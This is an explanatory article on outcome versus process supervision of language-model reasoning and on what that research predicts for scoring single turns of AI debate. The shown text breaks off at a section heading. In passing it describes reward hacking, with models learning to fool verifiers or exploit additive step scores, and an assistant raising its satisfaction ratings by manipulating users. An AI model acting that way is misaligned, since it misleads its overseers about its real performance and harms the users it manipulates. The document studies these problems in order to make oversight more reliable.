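# Outcome and process supervision of reasoning, and what they predict about scoring single turns of an AI debate

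## What do outcome supervision, process supervision and turn-level judging mean?

Large language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a hard problem. In training, outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, such as whether the answer is correct. Process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step of the reasoning, where a step is one unit of a single model's work, often one line. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two on a language task. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) followed with a stronger model and harder mathematics.

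Developers who train models through AI debate face the same choice. Two models argue in front of a judge, and training rewards the one that wins. The judge normally gives one verdict at the end, although the verdict depends on several contributions. A developer could instead have each contribution graded separately.

### A right answer through a wrong step

Take an easy question: a 64-litre tank holds 16 litres of water, so what percentage of the tank is full? Suppose a model writes this:

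1. The full part of the tank is 16/64.
2. There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom. Cross out both: 16/64 = 1/4.
3. 1/4 is 25 percent. Answer: 25.

The answer is right, but line 2 is invalid because digits do not cancel like that. The same move would turn 26/64, which is about 41 percent, into 2/4.

Under outcome supervision, a checker compares 25 with the reference answer and marks the whole solution correct. If training then rewards the solution, it strengthens all three lines, including the bad one. Under process supervision, a grader passes line 1 and fails line 2. Conventions differ on line 3. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first incorrect step, partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision fair. Under that rule, both methods give the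 same information about a fully correct solution, and process supervision adds only the location of the first error in a faulty one.

Solutions like this one are common enough to matter, but estimates of their frequency vary widely. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of the correct answers from three small models. Those percentages depend on a cut-off on the paper's own scale of reasoning quality. In a study by Uesato and colleagues, human raters found mistakes in 3 to 20 percent of solutions with correct answers, depending on how the model was trained.

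This is partly because a model may not need its written reasoning to get the answer. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), researchers made models give a final answer with no working. The correct answer was still fairly often among the top candidates, especially on problems where the written solution had jumped to its conclusion without support. Some answers are easy to guess, but the researchers thought memorization of the training data was also a significant cause.

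### Reward models and their two uses

People cannot grade every solution a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict the grades. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of their training problems, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a "verifier" to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. This kind of verifier is now usually called an outcome reward model, or ORM. Cobbe and colleagues knew that some of the solutions they labelled correct were like the one about the tank.

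A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on about 800,000 step labels from human graders, who could mark a step positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step might be technically valid but a poor idea. To score a whole solution, they multiplied together the model's probabilities that each step was correct. If a PRM gave the three lines about the tank 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90, the solution would score about 0.04.

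The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained gives a score after every step, not only at the end, just as their PRM does. The ORM estimates whether the solution will end in the right answer, and the PRM estimates whether the steps so far are correct. After line 2 of the tank solution, a perfect ORM would give a high score, because 1/4 leads to 25, and a perfect PRM would give a low one. A score given partway through an argument can therefore estimate either whether the argument is sound so far or whether it will succeed, and in a debate the two could differ widely.

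*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of these models into two groups. One is choosing among finished solutions, as in best-of-N, where a model writes N candidates and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The model that writes the candidates does not change. With N set at 100, Cobbe and colleagues improved results roughly as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have.

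The other use is training the writer by reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard vocabulary. A program (the agent) takes actions, receives a reward, and learns a rule of behaviour (the policy) that maximises its expected total reward. Here the policy is the language model, an action is a step or a single token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward can come from an answer checker, an ORM, a PRM or a judge.

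Training demands more of a grader than selection does. Even with selection, Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy rise up to about 400 candidates and then fall, which they attributed to the search finding solutions that fooled the verifier. In reinforcement learning, the writer itself shifts towards whatever scores well. When its measured reward rises without it getting better at the intended task, researchers call this reward hacking. Lightman and colleagues found that step grading can select better solutions, but they deliberately left out reinforcement learning of the writer, so their finding doesn't show whether step rewards train better writers.

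### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions where a person cannot tell whether an answer is right just by looking at it. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and each agent learns to maximise its probability of winning. The agents train by self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself, much as Go programs learn by playing against themselves.

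Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice points out that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind. A judge who had to pick a winner after each turn could easily have switched every time. Irving and colleagues warn against stopping as soon as the judge feels able to decide.

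The debate follows one line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, leaving out the beaches, the weather in February and the case for Hawaii. The hope is that if both players are strong, the line they contest is good evidence about the rest of the tree, just as one game between two professionals is evidence about which of them is better at Go.

The case for debate rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because a lie gives the opponent something to expose. The theoretical support is an analogy with complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. If the algorithm judges a single answer directly, it can handle only problems whose solutions are quick to check (the class NP). If it judges a perfectly played debate, it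 can handle problems in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in length-limited Go.

In a small 2018 debate experiment, a classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a lying debater each declared a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. These debaters searched for good moves with full access to the judge and were not trained, so the result supports debate as a game but doesn't show whether trained debaters would learn to play it well.

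That gap remains. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language post that accompanied the paper, Amodei and Irving wrote that nothing guarantees that self-play will arrive at optimal play or correct statements, and that humans might be poor judges. A later argument for the method, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explicitly requires a developer to show that training has come close to an equilibrium of the game, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

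Current experiments often use an asymmetric version of debate, in which one debater, the proposer, offers an answer and the other, the critic, attacks it. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes such a protocol and stresses that debate here is a way of training models, though many readers take it for a way of running them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that their team keeps only the proposer's first response at deployment, so users don't see the argument. The critique and rebuttal are there to make the training signal more accurate. The first response matters most to users and is the turn furthest from the verdict.

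### One verdict, three turns

A turn is one proposal, critique or rebuttal by one debater. Suppose a proposer answers the tank question properly, dividing 16 and 64 by 16 to get 1/4, or 25 percent. The critic falsely claims that 16/64 does not reduce to 1/4. In the rebuttal, the proposer defends the step by crossing out the sixes in 16/64. The judge sees that this method is invalid, loses confidence in the answer and rules for the critic.

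If a single verdict sets the reward, the proposer gets zero for both its sound proposal and its foolish rebuttal, while the critic gets the full reward despite having said something false. Working out which earlier steps or turns caused a final result is called the credit assignment problem, and the verdict alone doesn't help solve it here.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting in its three-turn debates. The proposer's reward is its share of the judge votes, the critic's reward is the remaining share, and the rebuttal receives the same reward as the original solution.

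To illustrate the size of the error, suppose this proposer wins 40 percent of debates on the question overall, and 60 percent of those in which the proposal is sound. The advantage of a turn is how much it raises the expected final reward above the average from the same point. One can estimate it with rollouts, by sampling many continuations from that point to the end of the debate and averaging the verdicts. A simple training method instead subtracts the average reward for the question from the reward in this debate, and applies the difference to everything the debater wrote.

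| Event | Proposer's chance of winning afterwards | Change | Credit from the single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of debate | 0.6 × sound + less when unsound = 0.4 | | |
| Sound proposal | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 to the proposer |
| False critique, no worse than usual | 0.6 | 0 | +0.4 to the critic |
| Bad rebuttal | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 to the proposer |
| Judge rules for the critic | 0 | −0.1 | |

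The proposal should have received +0.2 but received −0.4. The changes add up to −0.4, so the verdict gives the correct total but divides it incorrectly.

This problem matters less over many debates. Sound proposals win 60 percent of the time, against 40 percent overall, so on average they still receive their +0.2. The bad rebuttal adds noise, which takes more debates to average out. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes spreading one result evenly over everything as a crude approximation that still works for shorter outputs. It becomes less informative for software agents that act for 10 to 100 turns or more, where one wrong call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The debate has only three turns, which is a reason not to expect too much from assigning credit more finely.

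The alternative is a turn score, a reward attached to one debate turn. Irving and colleagues considered something close to it in 2018, with a fresh pair of agents for every round and a judge deciding who won each pair of statements. An agent speaking in round seven would then have no motive to defend a lie told by a different agent in round two. But the judge may find it much harder to grade a statement from the middle of a debate than to judge the whole debate. Similarly, an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but can't say which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game.

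The nearest precedent for testing whether scoring each turn trains better debaters than a single verdict does is work on mathematics and code, where researchers have compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers since 2022. Applying that work to debate means treating a turn as a step and the verdict as a final answer. Neither match is exact, because a rival trained to win writes some of the turns, and the verdict is an opinion that a debater can sway. These differences leave open how many of the earlier findings apply to debate.

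## Does grading each step make a better grader?

Graders trained on step labels have usually been better at picking the best of many finished mathematics solutions than graders trained on final answers, as long as the step labels were accurate and plentiful. Most of that advantage disappears outside mathematics. The usual argument for step grading rests on two studies, from 2022 and 2023, that used models that are weak by current standards. The studies seem to contradict each other, so it matters what each one measured.

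### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in several ways, ranging from feedback on answers alone to feedback on the reasoning. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

For outcome supervision, the model started with only five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept the solutions that reached the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. This is process supervision in a loose sense, because nobody marked the model's own steps. Imitation requires hundreds of tokens of human writing per question, while filtering by answer requires one to four.

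The study measures final-answer error, the share of test problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. Trace error therefore covers only mistakes that checking the answer would miss. In one problem from the paper, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly works out that he uses six masks a day, then states that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two, which gives the right answer for two days.

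At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. A majority vote takes the most common answer among them. With a reward model, each solution's vote counts in proportion to its score.

| Training of the writer | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
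| Filtering by answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then filtering by answer | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then training on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without a reward model, the two kinds of training led to nearly the same final-answer error, 22.3 against 23.5 percent, but the model trained on answers alone made many more reasoning mistakes that didn't show in the final answer. Uesato and colleagues report a best trace error, the rate of such mistakes, of 12.4 percent for reinforcement learning on final answers and 3.8 percent for their best process-based method.

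That summary is a little too simple, because the 12.4 percent comes from a model that had seen no human-written solutions except the five in its prompt. A model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers got down to 3.7 percent, so much of the gap seems to come from the human solutions rather than the later grading. The direction of the difference is believable, but its size is also uncertain because the raters disagreed a lot. Counting a mistake only when both raters saw it lowers the 12.4 percent to 2.1, and counting it when either rater did raises it to 22.8. The same range for the 3.8 percent is 0.5 to 7.1.

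Most of these rows compare writers. Comparing graders requires holding the writer fixed and changing only the model that chooses among its solutions. With the imitation-trained writer, moving from the ORM to the PRM cut final-answer error from 14.8 to 14.1 percent, or about nine problems out of 1,319, and trace error from 4.4 to 3.5 percent. When the system declined to answer the 30 percent of questions with the lowest scores, error on the rest fell roughly fivefold with either grader.

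The PRM was barely better, probably in part because it had little to learn from. Human annotators had checked only 1,560 solutions for it, and the researchers started its training from the finished ORM, which had learned from 96 solutions per problem.

Another reason is that the ORM already did much of what a PRM does. Its predictions matched the human step labels, which it wasn't trained on, 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for its own outcome labels.

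A plausible explanation is that learning to notice bad steps is easier than predicting the outcome directly, which would require the ORM to solve the problem internally and compare answers. In mathematics, bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. The other results fit this explanation. Choosing with the ORM cut the imitation-trained writer's trace error from 11.4 to 4.4 percent, even though trace error only counts solutions that already have the right answer. When the researchers trained the five-example model on ORM scores instead of on answers, its trace error fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. So a real ORM, unlike a perfect one, may well give a lower score to a solution that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes.

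Uesato and colleagues warn against expecting this result in other domains. In arithmetic, there are few ways to reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. They contrast this with an assistant that gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. A model trained to predict those ratings would learn to score the manipulation highly. A debater trying to persuade a judge looks more like that assistant than like a model doing arithmetic.

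### Competition mathematics

Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a much harder set of problems, with a more capable model and far more step labels. They had a fixed model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and compared ways of choosing one. The PRM chose a solution with the right answer on 78.2 percent of problems and the ORM on 72.4 percent. A majority vote, which needs no grader, got 69.6 percent. The PRM was ahead at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number rose, which suggests it gave high scores to wrong solutions less often than the ORM did.

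These figures are out of date as measures of ability. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's 2024 model o1-mini at 90 percent on a 500-problem version of MATH, with one attempt per problem and no grader. The comparison between the two graders is still informative, but the large experiment didn't test them fairly. The ORM had about ten times as much training data as the PRM, and the researchers deliberately weighted the PRM's data heavily towards convincing wrong solutions. The ORM's labels also came from checking only final answers, so solutions that reached the right answer by luck were labeled correct.

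Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, controlled comparison. Human labelling cost too much to repeat under several conditions, so the large PRM stood in for the human graders. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- The large PRM marked each step, up to the first mistake.
- The large PRM gave one overall verdict on the solution.
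- A checker compared the final answer with the reference.

They then trained a small reward model on each set of labels and had each model choose among 500 solutions. The model trained on step marks did best at every amount of data. The model trained on overall verdicts came second, and the one trained on answer checking came last.

The gap between the overall verdicts and answer checking comes from solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The large PRM fails many of these, while the answer checker passes them all. This advantage comes from using a labeller that checks the reasoning, not from feedback on individual steps, since the small reward model still gets only one label per solution. The gap between step marks and overall verdicts comes from telling the small model where the mistake is.

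Lightman and colleagues preferred the outcome baseline that uses the large PRM's verdicts to the one that uses an answer key, because they thought MATH has an unusual number of right answers reached by faulty reasoning, but they left readers to decide which is fairer. Their preference seems right for debate. A judge reads the arguments before deciding, so the verdict is more like an overall grade from the large PRM than a comparison with an answer key. The verdict therefore already includes part of the benefit that people credit to step grading, and turn scores could add only the rest.

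They attribute the remaining benefit to credit assignment. On a hard problem, most of a model's solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so labeling a solution "wrong" adds little information. Step labels add more because they also show how much of the solution was correct.

To check that the graders weren't just good at familiar problems, the researchers also tested them on exams newer than the model's training data. These were AP exams, which American high-school students take in college-level courses, and the AMC, a mathematics competition. Each method chose among 100 solutions.

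| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on all four exams. The ORM did worse than a majority vote on every AP exam and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions. A majority vote works badly when most attempts fail, as they did on the AMC, so even a mediocre grader helps there. Each exam has few questions, so the result for any one exam is imprecise. Chemistry and physics are also similar to mathematics, so these results are little evidence of how the graders would do in law or history.

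OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but the researchers trained only the grader on step labels. OpenAI said nobody knew how far the results would generalise beyond mathematics.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Most of the apparent conflict between the 2022 and 2023 studies disappears on a closer reading. At first glance, the 2022 study seems to show that step feedback makes little difference to answers, and the 2023 study that it makes a large difference.

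Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels, while Lightman and colleagues had about 800,000 and think this difference explains why the two studies disagree. In their controlled experiment, a grader trained on a small amount of step labelling did about as well as one trained on a large amount of outcome labelling, which is the comparison the 2022 study made. With equal amounts, the grader trained on step labels did better. Step labels are therefore more informative per solution, but not necessarily better value for money, since checking an answer costs almost nothing and a human step label is expensive.

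Difficulty probably matters too. GSM8K problems are short and the model solved most of them, so a wrong answer often makes the mistake fairly easy to locate. MATH solutions have more places where a mistake can occur. Model strength seems to matter less, because step labels also helped the small reward models in the 2023 experiment.

The studies also counted different errors. The 2023 study reported only final-answer results, while the clear difference in 2022 was in trace error. The 2022 results could reasonably support using cheap outcome labels if someone only needs correct answers, or process supervision if they need to rely on the reasoning, as a teacher does.

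### Outside mathematics

For a few years, most of the evidence for PRMs came from mathematics and related fields. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, ran the comparison across 14 subjects, including law, history, psychology and engineering. They also separated two questions that earlier work had often mixed together: whether the grader judges steps or whole solutions, and whether it writes anything before judging. A discriminative grader reads the solution and outputs a number. A generative grader writes a critique before giving its verdict, and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes, this is correct", averaged over several critiques.

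The older finding held again on mathematics, with the human step labels from the 2023 study. Among discriminative graders, the PRM beat the ORM, and the smaller ORM did worse than a majority vote. Generative graders did better than discriminative ones, but among them the one that judged whole solutions did slightly better than the one that judged each step.

The picture changed on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. These are the results when each grader chose among 16 solutions by a small Llama model, which was right 50.3 percent of the time on a single attempt:

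| Grader | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 57.2% |
| Discriminative ORM | 65.4% |
| Discriminative PRM | 65.6% |
| Generative ORM | 70.0% |
| Generative PRM | 64.3% |

Judging steps made no real difference for discriminative graders, but it lowered generative graders' scores by nearly six points. The generative ORM also performed best overall when Lee and colleagues changed the model that wrote the solutions, and on a separate set of graduate-level science questions. A better grader could still have scored much higher, because at least one of the 16 solutions was right for 86 percent of questions.

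Lee and colleagues give several explanations for the weak results of step grading, and they aren't equally convincing.

One explanation is length. If a grader must pass every step, each extra step is another chance to fail a good solution by mistake. If it wrongly fails 2 percent of sound steps, independently, a sound five-step solution passes about 90 percent of the time and a sound fifty-step solution only 36 percent. The paper shows formally that, under certain assumptions about how errors vary and correlate, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed bound. In the experiments, both PRMs got worse relative to the ORMs on longer solutions. But across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the benefit of the grader was −0.61 for the generative PRM and close to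 zero (−0.06) for the discriminative one. A three-turn debate would in any case leave little room for errors to accumulate this way.

Another explanation is that PRM training usually assumes every step after the first wrong one is also wrong, while newer reasoning models often notice a mistake and fix it. In one mathematics test set, about 15 percent of solutions reached the right answer despite a wrong step, and PRMs did particularly badly on these. Larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones, possibly because they had learned the assumption better.

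This test's definition also covers solutions that never recover from their errors. The tank solution with the crossed-out sixes would qualify, and a PRM that rejected it would be marked down for doing what its designers wanted. The result shows that PRMs are poor at predicting whether such solutions end in the right answer, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the steps.

The ORMs used the reasoning in these solutions, much as the 2022 ORM appeared to, and didn't just recognise the answers. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' performance dropped sharply.

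The most persuasive explanation is that the PRMs learned from less reliable labels than the ORMs. Human experts in law or medicine are expensive, so a larger Llama model, which can make mistakes, labelled the steps for MMLU-Pro, while the outcome labels came from an answer key. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the human labels in the mathematics data, the discriminative PRM deteriorated quickly.

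The generative PRM was less affected by flipped labels, but it trained mostly on short solutions and was then tested on long ones. Its training examples were critiques written by another model, and the researchers kept a critique only if its step verdicts agreed with the labels. Critiques of long solutions rarely passed that filter. The PRM had about 94,000 training critiques, compared with 172,000 for the generative ORM. Loosening the filter let more long solutions through but didn't improve the results.

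So the experiment shows that step grading loses outside mathematics with the step labels people can afford, but not whether it would still lose if those labels were as good as the answer key. Lee and colleagues still recommend a discriminative PRM when solutions are short, labels are clean and speed matters. The discriminative PRM takes about a hundredth of the generative ORM's time per solution.

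### Graders that reason before they judge

Work from 2026 mostly points the same way, with the form of the grader mattering at least as much as whether it judges steps.

The clearest example is from autoformalization, the translation of problems from ordinary language into formal code that a solver program can check. A translation can misstate the problem without changing the solver's verdict, so the solver can't detect the mistake. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), the PRM caught 16 percent of such errors and the ORM 59 percent, although a step grader might be expected to find them because they closely resemble right answers reached through a wrong step. On the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1, the PRM got 0.25, the ORM 0.50 and a generative verifier 0.83.

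A badly placed cut-off between pass and fail could explain part of the PRM's poor result. But the generative verifier also did better on AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It scored about 0.96, while the PRM scored 0.80 at best. The verifier's practical benefit was modest, though. When choosing among eight translations, it was right 64 percent of the time on mixed sets, compared with 58 percent for a random choice.

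A generative grader can also grade either one step or a whole solution. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses the same method for both. For software agents, the method chose among candidate actions at every step. Going from one candidate to nine raised success from 48.7 to 55.7 percent on TauBench and from 49.8 to 54.3 percent on Terminal-Bench. For whole solutions, the method raised accuracy from 71.5 to 90.0 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 23.5 to 33.0 percent on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of software repairs. The gains were larger for whole solutions, but the tasks differ, so this isn't evidence that whole-solution grading is better. An agent may be unable to undo a bad action, which is a good reason to check each action before the agent takes it.

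Good graders don't seem to need step labels for their own training either. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trained verifiers by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the final verdict on a solution was right and −1 if wrong. When a 4-billion-parameter verifier chose among candidate solutions, accuracy on the 500-problem version of MATH rose from 73.8 percent with 32 candidates to 79.0 percent with 128, and was still rising. But Cobbe and colleagues' verifier got worse only beyond about 400 candidates, so 128 may be too few to show the same problem.

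PRMs still have some use. In mathematics, combining outcome and step labels gives a small improvement over step labels alone. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) includes a test with six writers and between 8 and 128 candidates. Adding outcome labels to an existing process model raised average accuracy from 72.1 to 73.4 percent, and the paper's new method, which also uses both kinds of label, reached 74.4 percent.

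Unlike a verdict on the whole solution, a PRM can also show where the mistake is. On ProcessBench, a test that asks for the first wrong step in a solution, a PRM trained by Rahman and colleagues scored 67.5 out of 100, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o, a much more general model from 2024. An earlier PRM trained on the human labels from the 2023 study scored 56.5. Scoring single debate turns would depend on this ability, and these graders were far from reliable at it even in mathematics, where a step is usually either valid or not.

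*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey with some experiments of its own, similarly concludes that PRMs are often the better choice for selecting solutions when intermediate mistakes matter and reliable step scores exist. Both kinds of reward model, especially discriminative ones, still generalize poorly to unfamiliar subjects and formats. The survey also warns that a grader's accuracy at telling good reasoning from bad may be a poor guide to its usefulness for selection, search or reinforcement learning, and that the case for PRMs is weaker when their scores are used to train the writer.

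## Does rewarding each step train a better reasoner?

In several experiments with small models, rewarding each step trained better reasoners than rewarding only the outcome, usually by a few percentage points. But DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave up on process reward models (PRMs) while developing R1 and got strong results by rewarding correct final answers. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the early small experiments compared one learned grader with another, while DeepSeek replaced the learned grader with a program that checks answers.

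### Step rewards in a 7-billion-parameter model

In *MATH-SHEPHERD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early result in favour of step rewards. They took two models that had already learned from worked solutions and trained them further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one version, an ORM scored each solution at the end, and in the other, a PRM scored it at the end of every step. For a simpler baseline, they sampled eight solutions per question and trained the model to imitate the correct ones. The table gives accuracy with one attempt per problem.

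| Training | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.9% | 28.6% | 66.6% | 19.2% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% | 68.5% | 19.9% |
| Outcome rewards (ORM) | 81.8% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| Step rewards (PRM) | 84.1% | 33.0% | 73.2% | 21.6% |

Step rewards did better than outcome rewards in all four comparisons, but the differences are modest. The 2.3-point difference on GSM8K is about 30 of 1,319 problems, and outcome rewards alone produced 61 to 67 percent of the improvement in each column.

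The researchers labelled each step by having a model continue the unfinished solution several times and checking whether any continuation reached the right answer. No human judged the reasoning, and both graders' training labels came from the same answer key. The PRM's advantage therefore came from using more computation with that key to find roughly where each solution went wrong.

The outcome version rewarded the ORM's estimate of correctness, although the researchers knew the answers to the training questions and could have rewarded correctness directly. The experiment therefore shows that a learned step grader trained these models better than a learned outcome grader. It doesn't show how either compares with simply checking the final answers, which later became the more important question.

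Reinforcement learning also eliminated the PRM's advantage over majority voting in choosing among the Mistral model's solutions. Before training, choosing among 256 solutions with the PRM gave 37.3 percent on a 500-problem version of MATH, compared with 35.1 percent for a majority vote. After training, the PRM gave 41.1 percent and the majority vote 42.3 percent. The researchers suspected that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved model. A grader for debate turns would face the same difficulty, since self-play is meant to make the debaters better than the ones whose debates the grader was trained on.

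### How the two rewards enter training

PPO needs an additional model that estimates the expected reward from each point in a solution. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that needs less compute and that most of the later work uses. GRPO instead samples a group of solutions to the same question and compares them with one another.

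Suppose the group has G solutions with rewards r₁ to r_G. Under outcome supervision, every token t in solution i gets the same advantage:

> A(i, t) = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

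Under process supervision, a PRM gives each step j of solution i a score r(i, j). GRPO pools all the step scores in the group into one set R and rescales them in the same way:

> s(i, j) = (r(i, j) − mean(R)) / std(R)

The advantage of a token is then the sum of the rescaled scores of its own step and all later ones:

> A(i, t) = sum of s(i, j) over every step j that ends at or after token t

Suppose a group contains two solutions to the tank question from the introduction, one that reduces 16/64 properly and one that crosses out the sixes. Both end in 25 percent, so outcome supervision gives both a reward of 1. Neither is above the group average, so the model learns nothing from the pair. Now suppose instead that a perfect PRM scores each line 1 or 0, with every line from the first mistake onwards scoring 0.

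| Line | Sound solution: score | Sound solution: advantage | Crossed-out sixes: score | Crossed-out sixes: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The full part is 16/64 | 1 | +2.12 | 1 | −2.12 |
| 2. Reduce to 1/4 | 1 | +1.41 | 0 | −2.83 |
| 3. Answer: 25 percent | 1 | +0.71 | 0 | −1.41 |

The invalid line gets the largest penalty, as intended. But line 1 of the faulty solution is correct and still gets −2.12, because its total includes the scores of the lines that follow. If the two solutions have identical first lines, the advantages of those lines cancel and the model becomes no more or less likely to write that line. So even with a perfect grader for every step, this formula doesn't isolate each step's contribution and still depends on comparing solutions. Because it adds up scores, it can also reward a model for writing extra steps that score well, one of several weaknesses that models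 learn to exploit.

In an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO with step rewards did better than GRPO with outcome rewards on two benchmarks. The researchers reported this result only as training curves. They built their reward models with the Math-Shepherd method, so the experiment again compared learned graders.

In a separate analysis of the 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote among many attempts, but not the chance that at least one attempt was right. This suggests that training with either reward made the model more often produce right answers it could already find, without extending the range of problems it could solve.

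### Mixing the two rewards

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared rewarding steps with rewarding correct final answers, using no learned grader for either. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculations matched those in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Three more runs used weighted mixtures of the two rewards.

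| Reward | Correct answers, 1,319 problems | Valid reasoning, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 56% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Step rewards beat answer checking by about ten points, a much larger margin than in the Math-Shepherd experiment. But the comparison is uneven, because the step reward gave the model information about the intermediate numbers in a human-written solution, rather than only whether its last number was right. Since the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer, the "steps only" reward probably also contained much of the outcome reward. Very small models also have the most to gain from such hints, because they rarely recover from an early mistake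 on their own.

According to the paper's abstract, step-only training produced more valid reasoning, but the paper's results rank it last for reasoning quality. Step-only solutions also differed most from the reference length, by an average of 6.5 steps compared with 3.6 for answer-only training, despite the length penalty. A likely reason is that the reward measured whether the numbers matched but not how the steps fitted together, so a model could score well by writing correct calculations within a contradictory argument. GPT-4o often found contradictions and structural inconsistencies when it reviewed the step-only solutions.

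Palandye and colleagues ran each condition once, so chance may explain some of these differences, including the odd result that adding a small step reward did worse than adding none. Validity, judged on 45 problems, is also a rough measure. Still, process-based training improved the answers in these experiments while the reasoning got worse, whereas in the 2022 experiments by Uesato and colleagues it improved the reasoning far more than the answers. The results differ because the step feedback measured different things. Scoring single debate turns would likewise train debaters towards whatever the score measures, which may not be what makes a turn good.

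### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

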